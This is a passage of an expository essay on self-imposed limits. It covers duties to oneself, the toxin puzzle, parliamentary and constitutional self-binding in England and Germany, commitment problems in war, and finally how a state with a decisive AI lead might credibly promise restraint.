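Under Kanygina's condition, a person can break a duty to herself, which the objection denied. But the condition protects a limit only against lapses, much as a notice period does. If Saloni had pledged in January never to test drugs on herself, and changed her mind in June after careful thought, she would then be free to test them. Kanygina allows that even a considered release may fail if the reason for it is too slight. It may be permissible to accept brain damage to save a battalion of soldiers, but not to save somebody's finger. In that case, though, the seriousness of the harm restricts the person, and would do so without any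 pledge.

The person under the duty must also judge for herself whether she has met the condition. Kanygina describes Linda, a diabetic who craves cake and asks herself what harm a piece or two could do. Linda has to judge whether her decision to eat is a considered one, and the craving may influence that judgment too.

Schaab uses Kanygina's condition, and a similar one of his own, to argue against the comparison with handcuffs. If genuine release is demanding, many attempts at it will fail, so the detainee doesn't have a key that always works. He adds that even a detainee with a working key is restrained, though perhaps less than one without. That is true of handcuffs, which at least slow her down, but she can still get out soon if she wants to. The point shows that Schofield has not proved his case, but not that the detainee is under a duty.

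Schaab's positive argument is a series of four cases. In each, a man would rather play video games than work on a paper.

- *No Contact*: He will later wish that he had worked. His later self could fairly demand that he work now, and only that later self, whom he can't reach, could release him.
- *Meet & Release*: The later self can travel back in time and release him in person.
- *Telepathy*: The later self can release him by a thought, of which he is directly aware.
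- *Practical Identities*: The demand comes from his own point of view as a philosopher, which he has at the same time as his point of view as a gamer. Only as a philosopher can he release himself.

Schaab argues that no step in the series removes anything a duty needs, so if the man has a binding duty in *No Contact*, he also has one in *Practical Identities*. The step to *Meet & Release* looks sound, since people who owe things to others can usually meet them and ask for release. *Telepathy* changes only how the answer travels. The step to *Practical Identities* is more doubtful, because the man can now supply the answer himself, whereas in *Telepathy* he has to wait for one he can't write. Schaab insists that the answer must still come from the right point of view, and that the man, as a philosopher, can't give a mere wish to play games as his reason. But someone who wants to play will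 easily think of a philosopher's reason for stopping work, such as that he would write better after a break. Kanygina also thinks that such accounts overstate inner conflict, because people usually try to reconcile their interests.

A reader who doubts that *No Contact* describes a duty can reject the whole series, and with it the argument. Schaab himself has serious objections to Schofield's account of that case. One is that the later self could grant a release only after the time for working had passed, when it would change nothing.

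### Plans and the toxin puzzle

Philosophers of rational choice ask a similar question without mentioning duty. If every option stays open, can an earlier decision give someone a reason to act against what he now prefers? In Verbeek's example, Ulysses leaves the office wanting to go home but knows that he will want to join his friends once he reaches the bar. Suppose that at the office he values an evening at home at 10 and an evening in the bar at 4, and that a detour round the bar would reduce the value of his evening at home by 2.

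A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what he will want later and picks the best plan he can expect to follow. Ulysses expects to go in if he passes the bar, so he takes the detour and ends up with 8. Verbeek explains that Elster recommends this approach because he thinks preferring one thing to another means choosing it when both are available. On this view, nobody can act against his current preference, so the only remedy is to remove the option.

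Edward McClennen argued for *resolute* choice in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and carries it out because he adopted it. Ulysses walks past the bar, goes home and gets the full 10. McClennen argues on pragmatic grounds that resolute people do better because they lose nothing to detours or ropes. This is a good reason to want to be resolute, but it is less clear that it gives Ulysses a reason to walk on once he is outside the bar and values the evening there more highly.

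Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, published in 1983, isolates this problem. A billionaire offers a woman a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink a vial of toxin tomorrow afternoon. The toxin would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. A brain scanner will check her intention at midnight, and if she passes, the money will be in her account by morning. She keeps it even if she never drinks the toxin. She may not arrange an outside incentive, such as a bet that she would lose by not drinking.

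In Kavka's toxin puzzle, a person will be paid if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon. She knows at midnight that by the afternoon she will either have the money or not, and that drinking can then only make her ill. Kavka concluded that she can't form the intention, because people can't intend to do something merely because having the intention would benefit them. A self-imposed limit raises the same problem if its benefits come from other people's trust and arrive before the agent has to hold back.

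David Gauthier disagreed. He thought she should ask in the afternoon whether carrying out her plan leaves her better off than if she had never adopted it. A million dollars and a day's illness are better than no money and no illness, so she should drink. Because she knows this at midnight, she can sincerely intend to drink. One objection is that she could do better still by keeping the money and pouring the toxin away. Gauthier answered that someone who planned to do that would not have got the money.

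Gauthier's test requires an agent to keep its plan only if keeping it leaves the agent better off than if it had made no plan. Suppose a merchant gains 50 in extra trade by announcing that he will stay out of a neighboring town. If entering the town later turns out to be worth 30, he is still better off than he would have been without the plan, so he should stay out. If the town grows and entry becomes worth 80, he would have done better without the plan, and the test no longer requires him to keep it. A forfeit of 50 for entering would have the same effect, and neither the test nor the forfeit restrains an agent that has grown enough to gain more than 50 by breaking its plan.

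Verbeek's own defense of plans rests on Ulysses's distrust of his judgment outside the bar. Govert den Hartogh compares the earlier self to a doctor, whose orders a patient follows because the doctor is better placed to judge. Verbeek agrees about Ulysses, but gives Mark as an example of someone who should not bind himself. Mark is 11, finds girls "totally yucky" and has noticed that slightly older boys don't. He has no reason to think that his judgment will be clouded at 16, so he shouldn't swear off girls now. An agent that gains knowledge as it gains strength may be more like Mark than like Ulysses, because the more it learns, the less reason it has to defer to its earlier decisions.

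A decision could carry weight of its own only by creating a new reason, which critics call bootstrapping. John Broome avoids this by holding that a decision creates no reason and only requires the person to carry it out or reconsider it. The person is then much like the man who promised the airport lift, who may not ignore his promise but can easily get out of it.

Verbeek thinks decisions sometimes create reasons. A mother has one treat and two equally deserving children, and decides that Peter will get it if a coin lands heads and Jane if it lands tails. It lands tails, so giving the treat to Peter would now be unfair to Jane. But Jane is another person, and if the mother had tossed a coin to choose between two cakes for herself and then eaten the one the coin didn't pick, nobody could have complained.

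These arguments all concern whether an agent has a reason to keep its limit, but people who rely on the limit need to know whether the agent will keep it. They can't easily tell a considered release from a lapse, and an agent may ignore even an excellent reason for restraint. Kavka's billionaire has a machine that reads intentions, but he pays only for what the woman intends at midnight and loses nothing if she pours the toxin away the next afternoon. A lender or a neighboring state cares about what the agent later does, and even a perfect reading of its intentions would not settle that, because the agent can still change its mind.

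## Monarchs, parliaments and constitutions that limit themselves

Hobbes's problem also arises in law. Suppose a parliament can make any law at any time, and it passes a law that it may never repeal. Its power has a limit whether or not this works, because either it can't repeal that law or it can't make a law unrepealable. The philosopher Peter Suber, in *Paradox of Self-Amendment*, treats this as the legal form of the paradox of omnipotence, best known from the question whether God can make a stone too heavy for God to lift.

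The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart distinguished two kinds of parliamentary omnipotence. A parliament with *continuing* omnipotence can always make any law it likes, so it can never give up any of that power. A parliament with *self-embracing* omnipotence can give up power for good, and is then no longer omnipotent. Suppose a parliament permanently bans taxes on salt, and a year later passes a salt tax. The tax stands if the parliament's omnipotence is continuing, but the courts throw it out if the omnipotence is self-embracing. Hart thought that the kind a country has depends on what its courts and officials accept, and can't be settled by logic.

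British courts treat Parliament's sovereignty as the continuing kind. *The Paradox of Omnipotence* (Law, 2005) quotes the jurist A. V. Dicey, who held that Parliament has "the right to make or unmake any law whatever". Parliament may be able to change the procedure by which it legislates, though lawyers disagree about how far. Some judges have begun to doubt Dicey's view. *Legislative Freedom in the United Kingdom* (Ekins) cites Lord Hope's remark in the *Jackson* case that Parliament's freedom to legislate is no longer without qualification. But the court upheld the Act at issue, so the remark has not yet constrained Parliament.

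The same puzzle arises when a constitution's amendment clause is used to amend itself. Suber (1990), in *The Paradox of Self-Amendment in American Constitutional Law*, reports that this has happened in 47 of the 50 American states. He agrees with the logicians that this is a contradiction, because the new clause contradicts the old clause that gave it authority. But courts treat the new clause as valid, and Suber thinks that settles the legal question. For similar reasons, he argues that "law can tolerate paradox but cannot tolerate immutability", and he expects clauses of the form "this rule may not be changed" to fail.

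If Hart and Suber are right, a legal limit binds a lawmaker only if other people will refuse to go along when he exceeds it. Spinoza made this point about kings in a passage that Elster reprints in *Ulysses Unbound*. Spinoza wrote that kings follow the example of Ulysses when they tell their judges to disregard even a royal command if it conflicts with established law. The judges then hold the king to the law as the crew kept Ulysses tied to the mast, provided the king can't replace them.

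### England after 1688

The early Stuart kings of England, James I and Charles I, dismissed chief justices who ruled against them, and could move a dispute to a court they controlled by issuing a proclamation. North and Weingast (1989) argue in *Constitutions and Commitment* that these powers made it hard for the Crown to borrow.

In 1617 James borrowed almost £100,000 in London for one year at 10%. When the year was up, he paid the interest but refused to repay the principal and demanded that the lenders renew the loan. He then paid no interest for several years. The Crown cut the rate to 8% in 1624 without asking the lenders, and repaid them only in 1628. Lenders had little choice, because the Crown imprisoned some people who refused, or pressed them into service abroad. In 1640 the government seized £130,000 of bullion that merchants had left in the Tower of London for safekeeping.

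Lenders who are free to refuse will charge a king more if he has the power to repudiate his debts. Suppose a lender can earn 5% elsewhere and thinks there is an 8% chance that the king will repay nothing. He has to charge the king about 14% to earn the same on average. If the chance falls to 1%, he needs only about 6%. The king therefore pays higher interest because he could repudiate his debts, even in years when he doesn't.

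North and Weingast think the desire to borrow again often leads a king to repay his debts, but not in a major war, when a king who may lose his throne cares little about his credit in ten years' time. It also fails to restrain him when he finds another lender. In the late thirteenth century, once Italian merchants were operating in England on a larger scale, Edward I no longer needed loans from the country's Jews and confiscated their wealth.

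In the Glorious Revolution of 1688, Parliament's supporters replaced James II with William III and Mary II. The settlement that followed took away several of the king's powers.

| What the king might want to do | Before 1688 | After 1688 |
|---|---|---|
| Change the terms of a loan | He could do it alone | He needed Parliament's assent |
| Raise money without Parliament | He often found a way | Only Parliament could authorize new taxes |
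| Spend money as he liked | He had wide discretion | Parliament could veto spending and audit it |
| Remove a judge | He could do it at will | It took a criminal conviction or a vote of both houses |

Many members of Parliament were wealthy and did not want the government to default. Parliament also began to earmark a new tax to pay the interest on each long-term loan. In 1694 the government founded the Bank of England to raise another loan, and investors took up a third of the loan on the first day. The Bank could not lend to the Crown without Parliament's consent.

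According to North and Weingast's figures, the English government's debt grew from 2 or 3% of national income in 1688 to about 40% in 1697. Most of the borrowing paid for a war against France.

| Period | Government debt (£ million) | Interest on a new long-term loan |
|---|---|---|
| 1688 | 1.0 | No such loans |
| 1693–95 | 8.4 | 14% |
| 1697 | 16.7 | 6.3% |
| 1698–1700 | 14.2 | 8% |
| 1720–21 | 54.0 | 5% |
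| 1730–31 | 51.4 | 3% |

The Crown hardly chose these limits, although writers on precommitment often use the settlement as their example of a ruler who gained by limiting his own power. Parliament's side had already removed two kings, Charles I and James II, and North and Weingast think the threat of removing another helped to keep the settlement in place. William accepted it partly because Parliament gave him enough revenue to fight France. The case suggests that a ruler can gain from limits on his power, but we can learn little from it about whether he has to impose them himself.

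### Doubts about the interest rates

Later historians have questioned how quickly lenders responded. Sussman and Yafeh (2006), in *Institutional reforms, financial development and sovereign debt Britain 1690-1790*, find that British rates stayed high and volatile for four decades after 1688, partly because of wars and instability. British rates moved with Dutch rates, and Britain did not borrow more cheaply than European countries that protected property less well. Private rates in London had also been falling well before the Revolution, and the city government was borrowing at about 4% around 1680, in line with Amsterdam.

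The historian Stephan Epstein gave a technical explanation for the fall in English interest rates after 1700. He argued that England had belatedly copied the Continent's financial methods, above all a single long-term public debt backed by general revenue. In the early 1690s, the Dutch paid less than 4% on long-term loans and France paid 5%, while England still relied on short-term loans at 10%.

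Cox (2012), in *Was the Glorious Revolution a Constitutional Watershed?*, replies that England lacked long-term debt for political reasons. Lenders would make long loans only to someone who could raise new taxes if the money ran short. Continental monarchs could do so themselves, but the English king needed Parliament. William III knew how long-term debt worked, but resisted giving Parliament control over it until 1693, when he was desperate for money.

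Cox also thinks interest rates are a poor measure of trust. A higher rate gives an unreliable king more to gain by repudiating the debt, so lenders protect themselves mainly by lending less and for shorter periods. Before 1693 nobody would voluntarily make the Crown a long-term loan, so there was no long-term rate. Once such loans existed, their cost fell from 13.5% in 1694 to 8.5% in 1699. Short-term rates fell only from about 10% to between 7 and 9%.

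Cox's argument explains why rates could stay high while borrowing soared, but it doesn't show that lenders had come to trust the constitution. Tax receipts averaged £1.53 million a year between 1665 and 1685 and had tripled by 1700, so lenders had reason to lend more even if the government was just as free to default. Cox would answer that taxes rose because of the constitutional change, which is plausible, but the war with France also gave Parliament a strong reason to vote for them.

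Cox disagrees with North and Weingast about how Parliament restrained the king. In their account, Parliament could veto a default. Cox points out that when the tax earmarked for a loan falls short, either side can cause a default by refusing to agree to a new tax. Parliament gained a veto over new borrowing and more control over the king's income. James II had received most of his revenue for life. William received the customs duties for six months, then for another six, then for terms of one, four and five years. Cox estimates that the revenue Parliament could cut off, discounted for the time until it expired, was worth 7% of the Crown's annual income under James and 69% under William and Mary.

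Unlike a fixed forfeit, this limit grew stronger as the king's ambitions grew. A king who wanted a bigger war needed more money, so he had more to lose by breaking with Parliament. But cutting off funds while troops were in the field could lose the war. Parliament gradually found a less damaging threat. It held ministers responsible for what the king did, and threatened to withhold money unless he dismissed those it objected to.

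### Parliament's promises about itself

North and Weingast give two reasons why Parliament, whose motives were no better than the king's, didn't start seizing property itself. Spending public money for private benefit now took the cooperation of Crown, Parliament and courts, and the merchants behind the ruling Whig party wanted the courts left alone. They also note that the checks on Parliament weakened as the Crown lost power in the later eighteenth century. Law concludes that the Revolution moved the paradox of omnipotence from the king to Parliament, which could now release itself from its promises as the king once could.

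With the Fixed-term Parliaments Act 2011, Parliament tried to limit the prime minister's power to choose the date of an election. Prime ministers had long been able to call one when the polls favored them. The Conservatives had just formed a coalition with the smaller Liberal Democrats, who had reason to fear that their partners would do this. The Act scheduled elections every five years. An earlier election required the votes of two-thirds of all members of the House of Commons, or 434 of 650, unless the government lost a vote of confidence and no government won one within fourteen days.

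The coalition lasted its full five years. In 2017 Theresa May wanted an early election, and the opposition agreed, so she got her two-thirds, by 522 votes to 13. Boris Johnson asked for an election three times in September and October 2019 and fell short each time, never getting more than 299 votes. The day after the third defeat, the government introduced a two-section bill that set an election for December 12, whatever the 2011 Act required. The bill needed only an ordinary majority, and it became law two days later. In 2022 Parliament repealed the 2011 Act and gave prime ministers back their old power.

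The Act bound Johnson for about two months because he led a minority government and could neither call an election alone nor find 434 votes. Parliament could set the two-thirds rule aside by simple majority at any time, so the Act never bound it. The 2019 bill received 438 votes, enough to meet the two-thirds requirement, but it still mattered because it let the government go ahead without knowing whether the largest opposition party would support it.

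Parliament made a much larger commitment when it passed the European Communities Act 1972, under which Britain joined what became the European Union. The Act gave European law priority in British courts. In the *Factortame* litigation of the early 1990s, judges refused to apply parts of a 1988 Act about fishing boats because they conflicted with European law. An earlier Parliament seemed to have bound a later one, though most lawyers thought that Parliament could still withdraw Britain if it said so clearly. In 2005, Law wrote that there was little question that British courts would honor a withdrawal, but he cited the legal scholar Jeffrey Goldsworthy's suggestion that Parliament might lose this power if officials came to believe that it no longer had it.

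They never came to believe it. After voters chose to leave in a 2016 referendum, Parliament authorized the government to give notice in 2017 and passed an Act in 2018 to repeal the 1972 Act. Britain left on January 31, 2020. Membership had lasted 47 years, although Parliament could have ended it at any time.

Leaving the EU was still harder than bypassing the 2011 Act. The EU's treaties set a two-year notice period, which the other members agreed to extend three times. Britain could have withdrawn its notice at any point before it left, so the delay gave it time to change its mind. The Treasury also expected to pay the EU between £35 billion and £39 billion to settle existing obligations. These obstacles may have put off earlier governments, but they didn't stop Parliament once the country had voted to leave.

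The power to repeal a law can also be useless in practice. On the strict view of parliamentary sovereignty, as Law observes, Britain can't permanently give up control of Canada or Australia. Parliament could repeal the Acts that made them independent, and British judges might feel obliged to treat the repeal as valid. But Britain can't get its old authority back, because nobody in Ottawa or Canberra would obey, and that has little to do with the wording of any statute.

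### A clause that forbids amendment

Germany has tried to put some decisions beyond its parliament's reach. Amending its constitution, the Basic Law of 1949, normally requires a two-thirds vote in both houses. But Article 79(3) forbids any amendment that affects the division of the country into states, the states' part in making federal law, or the principles in Articles 1 and 20, which include human dignity and democracy. The Federal Constitutional Court can strike down an amendment that breaks this rule.

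In March 1933 the Reichstag used its amendment power to give up its own authority, passing the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's cabinet make laws that departed from the constitution. The Nazis had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies and surrounded the chamber with stormtroopers, but they took care to get the two-thirds majority that an amendment required. The Basic Law of 1949 therefore barred any majority, however large, from lawfully doing the same.

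Whether they succeeded depends partly on whether Article 79(3) can itself be repealed, a question that Suber raises. The article does not list itself among the matters it protects, so a government might first repeal it and then amend whatever it liked. German lawyers generally reject this reading because it would make the article pointless, and the court would probably agree. Under Article 146, the Basic Law will lapse when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Article 79(3) therefore bars legislators from abolishing democracy by amendment, but not the people from replacing the whole document.

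The court has read the clause less strictly than it could have. In 1970 it considered an amendment that let the state secretly intercept mail and telephone calls, and that had a parliamentary body check the interceptions instead of the courts. Five judges upheld it, and three dissented because they thought it violated the principles that Article 79(3) protects. So judges can release lawmakers even from an unamendable clause, because they decide how much the protected principles cover.

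The German clause is much harder for a legislature to get round than the British Acts, which a government can override with a simple majority. A German government would need a compliant court or a new constitution. But if a government were willing to ignore the court, the obstacle in either country would be the willingness of soldiers, officials and citizens to disobey it.

### Convincing others and binding oneself

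In Law's account, people make commitments for two purposes. An *effective* commitment is meant to restrain the person who makes it. A dieter who keeps no cake in the house fails if he finds some and eats it, whatever his friends believe. A *persuasive* commitment is meant to convince other people that the person is restrained. A borrower gets his loan if the lender believes he will repay, whether or not anything would make him. Law gives the example of the sinking fund that Sir Robert Walpole introduced in the eighteenth century. The fund, which politicians raided for other things, was officially meant to pay off the national debt, but its real purpose was to convince the public that the government would pay.

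Low English interest rates show that lenders believed the government would pay, but not that it was unable to default. Lenders may trust a government that has paid them for decades even if it could stop paying at any time.

The United States government has long relied on trust of this kind. Congress created a Court of Claims to hear money claims against the United States, but no court can make Congress appropriate the money to pay. In 1962 a plurality of the Supreme Court concluded that the Court of Claims was a real court, partly because Congress had refused to pay its judgments only fifteen times in seventy years, which the justices considered a better record than that of private defendants. Such a court, Law thinks, makes the government's promises more credible even though it can't enforce them.

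Law's second distinction is between committing too little and committing too much. In *undercommitment*, others don't believe the agent is bound, so they refuse to deal with it. In *overcommitment*, the agent is bound so tightly that it suffers when circumstances change, or fears this so much that it won't commit at all. Law compares overcommitment to a total ban on divorce, which lets spouses rely on each other to stay but makes some people too frightened to marry.

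American states had both problems in the early nineteenth century. They had little cash, but they could offer investors charters to build roads, canals and bridges. Few people would invest if a state could take the charter back. In 1819 the Supreme Court held in *Dartmouth College* that a charter was a contract that the state could not rewrite, which made the states' promises much more valuable. But if every old charter implied a monopoly, then once railroads arrived, the owners of turnpikes and canals could block the new lines or demand payment to let them through.

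In 1837 the US Supreme Court had to decide whether a state was bound by a promise its charter had only implied. Massachusetts had chartered a toll bridge over the Charles River, which became extremely profitable. The state later chartered a second bridge, which would stop charging tolls once its investors had earned a set return. The first company sued, but its charter had never expressly promised a monopoly, and the Court ruled against it. Justice Joseph Story dissented, warning that nobody would risk money on a bridge if success only led the state to take away the profits. Holding the state only to its written promises leaves future lawmakers freer, but it helps investors only if they know which promises to ask for.

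An unamendable clause risks overcommitting a state more than a bridge charter does, because the state can usually buy out a bridge company. The German clause limits this risk by protecting broad principles and leaving most policy open.

### Whether constitutions are self-binding

Holmes (1988), in *Precommitment and the Paradox of Democracy*, asks why a constitution ratified two centuries ago should have so much power over Americans today. His answer, as Kis summarizes it in *Constitutional Precommitment Revisited*, is that a group can't decide anything until it has settled how to decide. If a club's members could reopen the voting rules at every meeting, they might never get to the budget. By making the rules hard to change, the founders of a constitution enable later generations to act together in ways they otherwise couldn't.

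In *Precommitment and Disagreement*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1998) disputes the comparison with Ulysses. He argues that settling on a voting rule doesn't rule out any particular decision, whereas Ulysses ruled out swimming to the Sirens. A bill of rights that judges enforce does rule out some decisions, so it is closer to Ulysses' rope, but Kis reports two objections that Waldron makes to that comparison too.

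Waldron's first objection is that citizens disagree in good faith. Ulysses knows that the song will cloud his judgment, but a later majority's judgment isn't clouded just because it understands free speech differently from the founders, and there is no reason to treat the founders' opinion as what the people really think. Waldron accepts that whole countries can panic, but thinks a rule that delays the decision would deal with that. His second objection is that judges have to use their own judgment to apply a constitution's abstract principles, whereas Ulysses told his crew exactly what to do.

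Elster later held that constitution-makers mostly bind other people, which is a further difficulty. This view fits the cases here, since the Whigs of 1689 restricted kings and the Germans of 1949 restricted majorities that did not yet exist. Rothwell lists this "binding-others" problem and the "non-bindingness" problem as the two main objections to constitutional precommitment.

Kis replies to Waldron without assuming that anyone's judgment will be clouded. He argues that it is enough for one way of making decisions to be more likely than another to get them right. Elected representatives have more time and information than ordinary voters, but they also have to win elections. Because they expect their rivals to do more harm, they may give in to a belief they have good reason to think is mistaken. Judges don't face this pressure, and one person can bring a case to court even if her group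 is too small to swing an election.

Kis answers the second objection by arguing that control after a decision can replace orders given before it. Voters can't tell representatives how to vote on every bill, but they can remove them at the next election. Similarly, legislators can't instruct judges, but they can overrule them by amending the constitution. Kis thinks amendment should be difficult but always possible for a broad and lasting coalition. Germany's Article 79(3) fails this test because it bars any amendment to the principles it protects.

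Kis also applies Waldron's objections to elected parliaments, which Waldron defends. A majority of representatives may disagree with a majority of citizens, and representatives, like judges, use their own judgment instead of taking orders. If these facts make judicial review undemocratic, they seem to make parliaments undemocratic too. Waldron could answer that voters can vote representatives out, but then his objection would be about accountability rather than disagreement or independent judgment.

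Kis's claim that courts with a power of review make fewer mistakes about rights is the weaker part of his case. He supports it by pointing to judges' incentives and procedures, because people who disagree about rights will also disagree about which rulings were mistaken. That is sensible, but politicians often appoint judges for their views, and Kis says little about the mistakes this may cause. His account also does not answer Elster. In Kis's model, voters restrain legislators and judges restrain them further, but the legislators did not choose this limit and can lift it only by assembling a coalition large enough to amend the constitution.

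## Why a rising state's promise of restraint is hard to believe

If a king exceeds his powers, his judges and parliament may refuse to go along with him. A state that promises restraint to another state has no court above it, so the other state has to judge for itself whether the promise will last. This is hard if the state making the promise is growing stronger, because it may eventually be too strong for anyone to punish it for breaking its word.

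### Threats and promises

Schelling (1956) argued in *An Essay on Bargaining* that the power to constrain an opponent "may depend on the power to bind oneself". Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. The buyer can say he won't pay more than $16,000, but the seller has no reason to believe him. So the buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would now cost him over $21,000 in all, so he would rather walk away. The seller has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

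The seller can still pay the third party a little to call off the bet, pointing out that he will collect nothing if the house sells for $16,000. Schelling suggests that bets with many people at once would be harder to undo. Governments have a stronger way to commit themselves. An American negotiator can hold out for better terms if Congress has fixed his position by law and won't meet again in time to change it. In *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he had the idea in graduate school and then watched it work for five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations.

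Most of the literature that grew out of this essay is about threats and how a state can prove that it will fight, whereas a rising state has to prove that it will hold back. Slantchev (2014) explains in *National Security Strategy* that a threat is a burden to the state that makes it when it fails, while a promise is a burden when it succeeds. A state that threatens war over an island loses nothing if the other side backs down, but a state that promises never to take the island has to do without it every year, even when taking it would be easy.

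### The peace that a declining state fears

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so there should always be some division that both prefer to fighting. *Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon, 1995) gives two main reasons why rational states sometimes fail to agree on one. They may have private information about their strength or resolve and a motive to misrepresent it, or they may both see a good deal but be unable to trust each other to keep it. Fearon calls the second a commitment problem, and it can arise even between states that know everything about each other. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) argues that large, rapid shifts in power produce this problem in several kinds of conflict that scholars had treated separately.

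Suppose two states divide a pie worth 1 this year and another next year. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, and the winner of a war this year takes both pies. The declining state has a 0.7 chance of winning this year, but only a 0.2 chance next year. As in Fearon's model, the rising state makes the demands, and the declining state accepts them or fights.

If the declining state fights now, it can expect 0.7 × 2 − 0.1, or 1.3. If it keeps the peace, it can get at most the whole pie this year, which is worth 1. Next year, fighting over the remaining pie would be worth only 0.2 − 0.1, or 0.1, so the rising state will offer it only 0.1. Peace is therefore worth at most 1.1, so the declining state attacks.

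The war leaves both states worse off than a reliable promise would. The rising state can expect 0.3 × 2 − 0.1, or 0.5, from fighting. If it could reliably promise the declining state 0.35 of next year's pie, peace would give the declining state 1.35 and the rising state 0.65. But next year the rising state could hand over only 0.1 and keep the other 0.25. The declining state knows this, so the promise doesn't stop the war.

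Now suppose the rising state can limit its own growth, so that the declining state's chance of winning falls only to 0.5. Fighting next year would then be worth 0.4 to the declining state, and peace could be worth as much as 1.4. Any deal that gives it between 1.3 and 1.4 leaves the rising state with between 0.6 and 0.7, so both do better than in a war. The cap works where the promise failed because the declining state will still be strong enough next year to fight for its 0.4, so it doesn't have to rely on trust. In this example, any cap that keeps the declining state's chance of winning above 0.4 leaves room for a deal.

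The figure of 1.1 depends on who makes the demands. If the declining state could make them next year, it would ask for 0.3, the most the rising state would accept, and peace would be worth as much as war. The result would be the same if the declining state could commit now to fighting next year over any offer below 0.3. Fearon notes the parallel between the rising state's inability to commit to restraint and the declining state's inability to commit to fighting.

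A longer future makes the problem worse. Fearon's own model has no last year. Suppose the odds are the same as in the example and stay at 0.2 from next year on, and each state values each year's pie at 90% of the previous year's. All the pies together are then worth ten pies today. If war costs the declining state one pie, attacking now is worth six pies to it and peace is worth at most 1.9. The declining state would attack unless war cost it at least six pies, because its weakness would be permanent and the rising state can hand over at most one pie now.

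On this account, the declining state need not expect an attack. It fights because it fears the peace that it will have to accept later. Fearon's example is Germany in 1914, whose leaders worried about the growth of Russia's army. Russia might have liked to promise that it would not press Austria-Hungary too hard in the Balkans. Fearon thinks that this promise was so plainly unenforceable that it was not worth proposing. A stronger Russia would have pursued a bolder Balkan policy whatever its motives, since Austria would have had to put up with it. (He doubts that this fear would have caused the war by itself.)

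A rising state can therefore gain by giving away or limiting some of its new strength. Fearon finds a precedent in the old European practice of compensation, in which the great powers expected a state that gained territory to let them gain some too. The practice worked best for land, which a state can hand over in a treaty. A state whose strength comes from a technology can't return the technology, but it could restore the balance by sharing it.

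### Four kinds of cost

A state that can't or won't cap its strength may try to make its pledge believable in other ways. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguishes two. A leader *ties his hands* if he arranges to suffer later for breaking his word, for example by making a public pledge that voters will hold him to. He *sinks costs* if he spends something now that he can't get back, which shows how much he cares. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, notes that mobilizing an army does both, because the state pays for it whether or not it fights and is then more likely to win if it does.

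Quek (2020) adds two more mechanisms in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*. A state can bear the costs of a signal now or later, and those costs may or may not depend on what it does next, which makes four combinations.

| When the state pays | It pays whatever it does later | What it pays depends on what it does later |
|---|---|---|
| Now | Sunk cost: building a nuclear base in an ally's territory | Reducible cost: building bomb shelters, which make a war less costly if it fights |
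| Later | Installment cost: running the base for years | Tied hands: losing votes if it breaks a public pledge |

Quek tested all four kinds of cost on 1,707 American adults in 2017. The participants read that Country X had threatened war over a piece of territory, at a cost to itself of 0, 2 or 10 on a ten-point scale, and judged how likely it was to carry out the threat. A cost of 10 made the threat more believable whatever its kind, but a cost of 2 did so only if it was reducible. This is some reason to prefer costs that a state can recover by keeping its word, but the participants were judging a threat from an unnamed country. A government deciding whether to attack a rising rival would probably examine the size of the cost more closely.

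### A decisive lead in AI

*Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) applies this theory to a United States that acquires AI systems able to outperform people at most mental work, well before any other country. Some writers think this could give it a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning the ability to prevail in every field of power indefinitely. Patell and Guest say it is not at all clear that this is possible, partly because the United States would also have to protect itself against nuclear retaliation. But a rival that expects the United States to gain such an advantage may be tempted to attack first. To prevent that, the United States would have to convince the rival that it would not engage in *trampling*, their term for using the advantage to threaten a rival's survival.

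The power shift in this case is extreme. A rival with almost no chance of winning a later war could expect almost nothing from a later peace unless the United States chose to be generous. A sum that seems enormous today might seem trivial to a country that AI had made many times richer. The country's aims could also change (a type shift), since elections replace presidents and a president may want different things once domination comes within reach.

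Sunk costs can help a state prove that it will fight, but they are nearly useless for proving restraint. Suppose the United States would lose 20 units of value in a war now, and later domination would be worth 100 to an aggressive American government and nothing to a restrained one. The restrained government would sacrifice up to 20 to avoid the war, while the aggressive one would sacrifice up to 120 to avoid the war and dominate later. Any sacrifice too large for the aggressive government is also too large for the restrained one, so no sacrifice can show a rival that the government is restrained. Sunk costs work better for threats because a state that really cares about the disputed territory gains more from being believed than a bluffer does. Installment costs fail to reveal restraint for the same reason as sunk costs, since an aggressive government would bear them while it waited for a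 chance to dominate.

Tying hands could work if breaking the pledge carried a penalty greater than 100. The rival still couldn't tell which kind of government it faced, but it wouldn't need to, because neither kind would attack. Patell and Guest doubt that public promises can produce penalties this large. American voters may not punish a president for breaking his word to a foreign adversary, especially if the country gains by it. Other states normally punish a breach in their later dealings with the offender, but a country with a decisive advantage may not need those dealings. Dan Reiter's evidence also suggests that states usually avoid tying their hands.

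Fearon uses two gunslingers to show why future dealings can fail to keep the peace. Each would rather live in peace than fight a duel, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. Neither can rely on punishing the other for an attack, however long they expect to be neighbors, because the attack may kill him. Patell and Guest accept that even a dominant United States would lose something by breaking its promise, since it would have to rule as a tyrant when it could have been a prosperous and admired country. But they don't expect this loss to be enough to prevent a breach.

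They also propose giving Congress a larger say before the United States strikes first, so that a president would need other people's cooperation to lift the limit. Much would depend on the wording. A 2014 bill defined significant armed conflict as combat by members of the armed forces that lasts, or that the president expects to last, more than a week. That definition might not cover an attack with AI-designed weapons, which might involve no soldiers and end much sooner. A rival would also have to believe that Congress would say no, even though Congress answers to the same voters as the president.

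Patell and Guest treat the type shift as a separate obstacle from the power shift, and offer a test for it. A rival refrains from attacking only if the chance of being trampled is no greater than its loss from war divided by its loss from being trampled. If it would lose 20 from war and 100 from being trampled, it will tolerate a chance of up to 20%. With those losses, a rival that is sure today's American government is restrained will still attack if it thinks there is a 30% chance that an aggressive one will be in office when the United States gains its advantage.

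This arithmetic assumes that an aggressive government would use the advantage. A penalty of more than 100 would deter that government, unless its leaders valued domination more than those who set the penalty had allowed for.

### Putting assets in other hands

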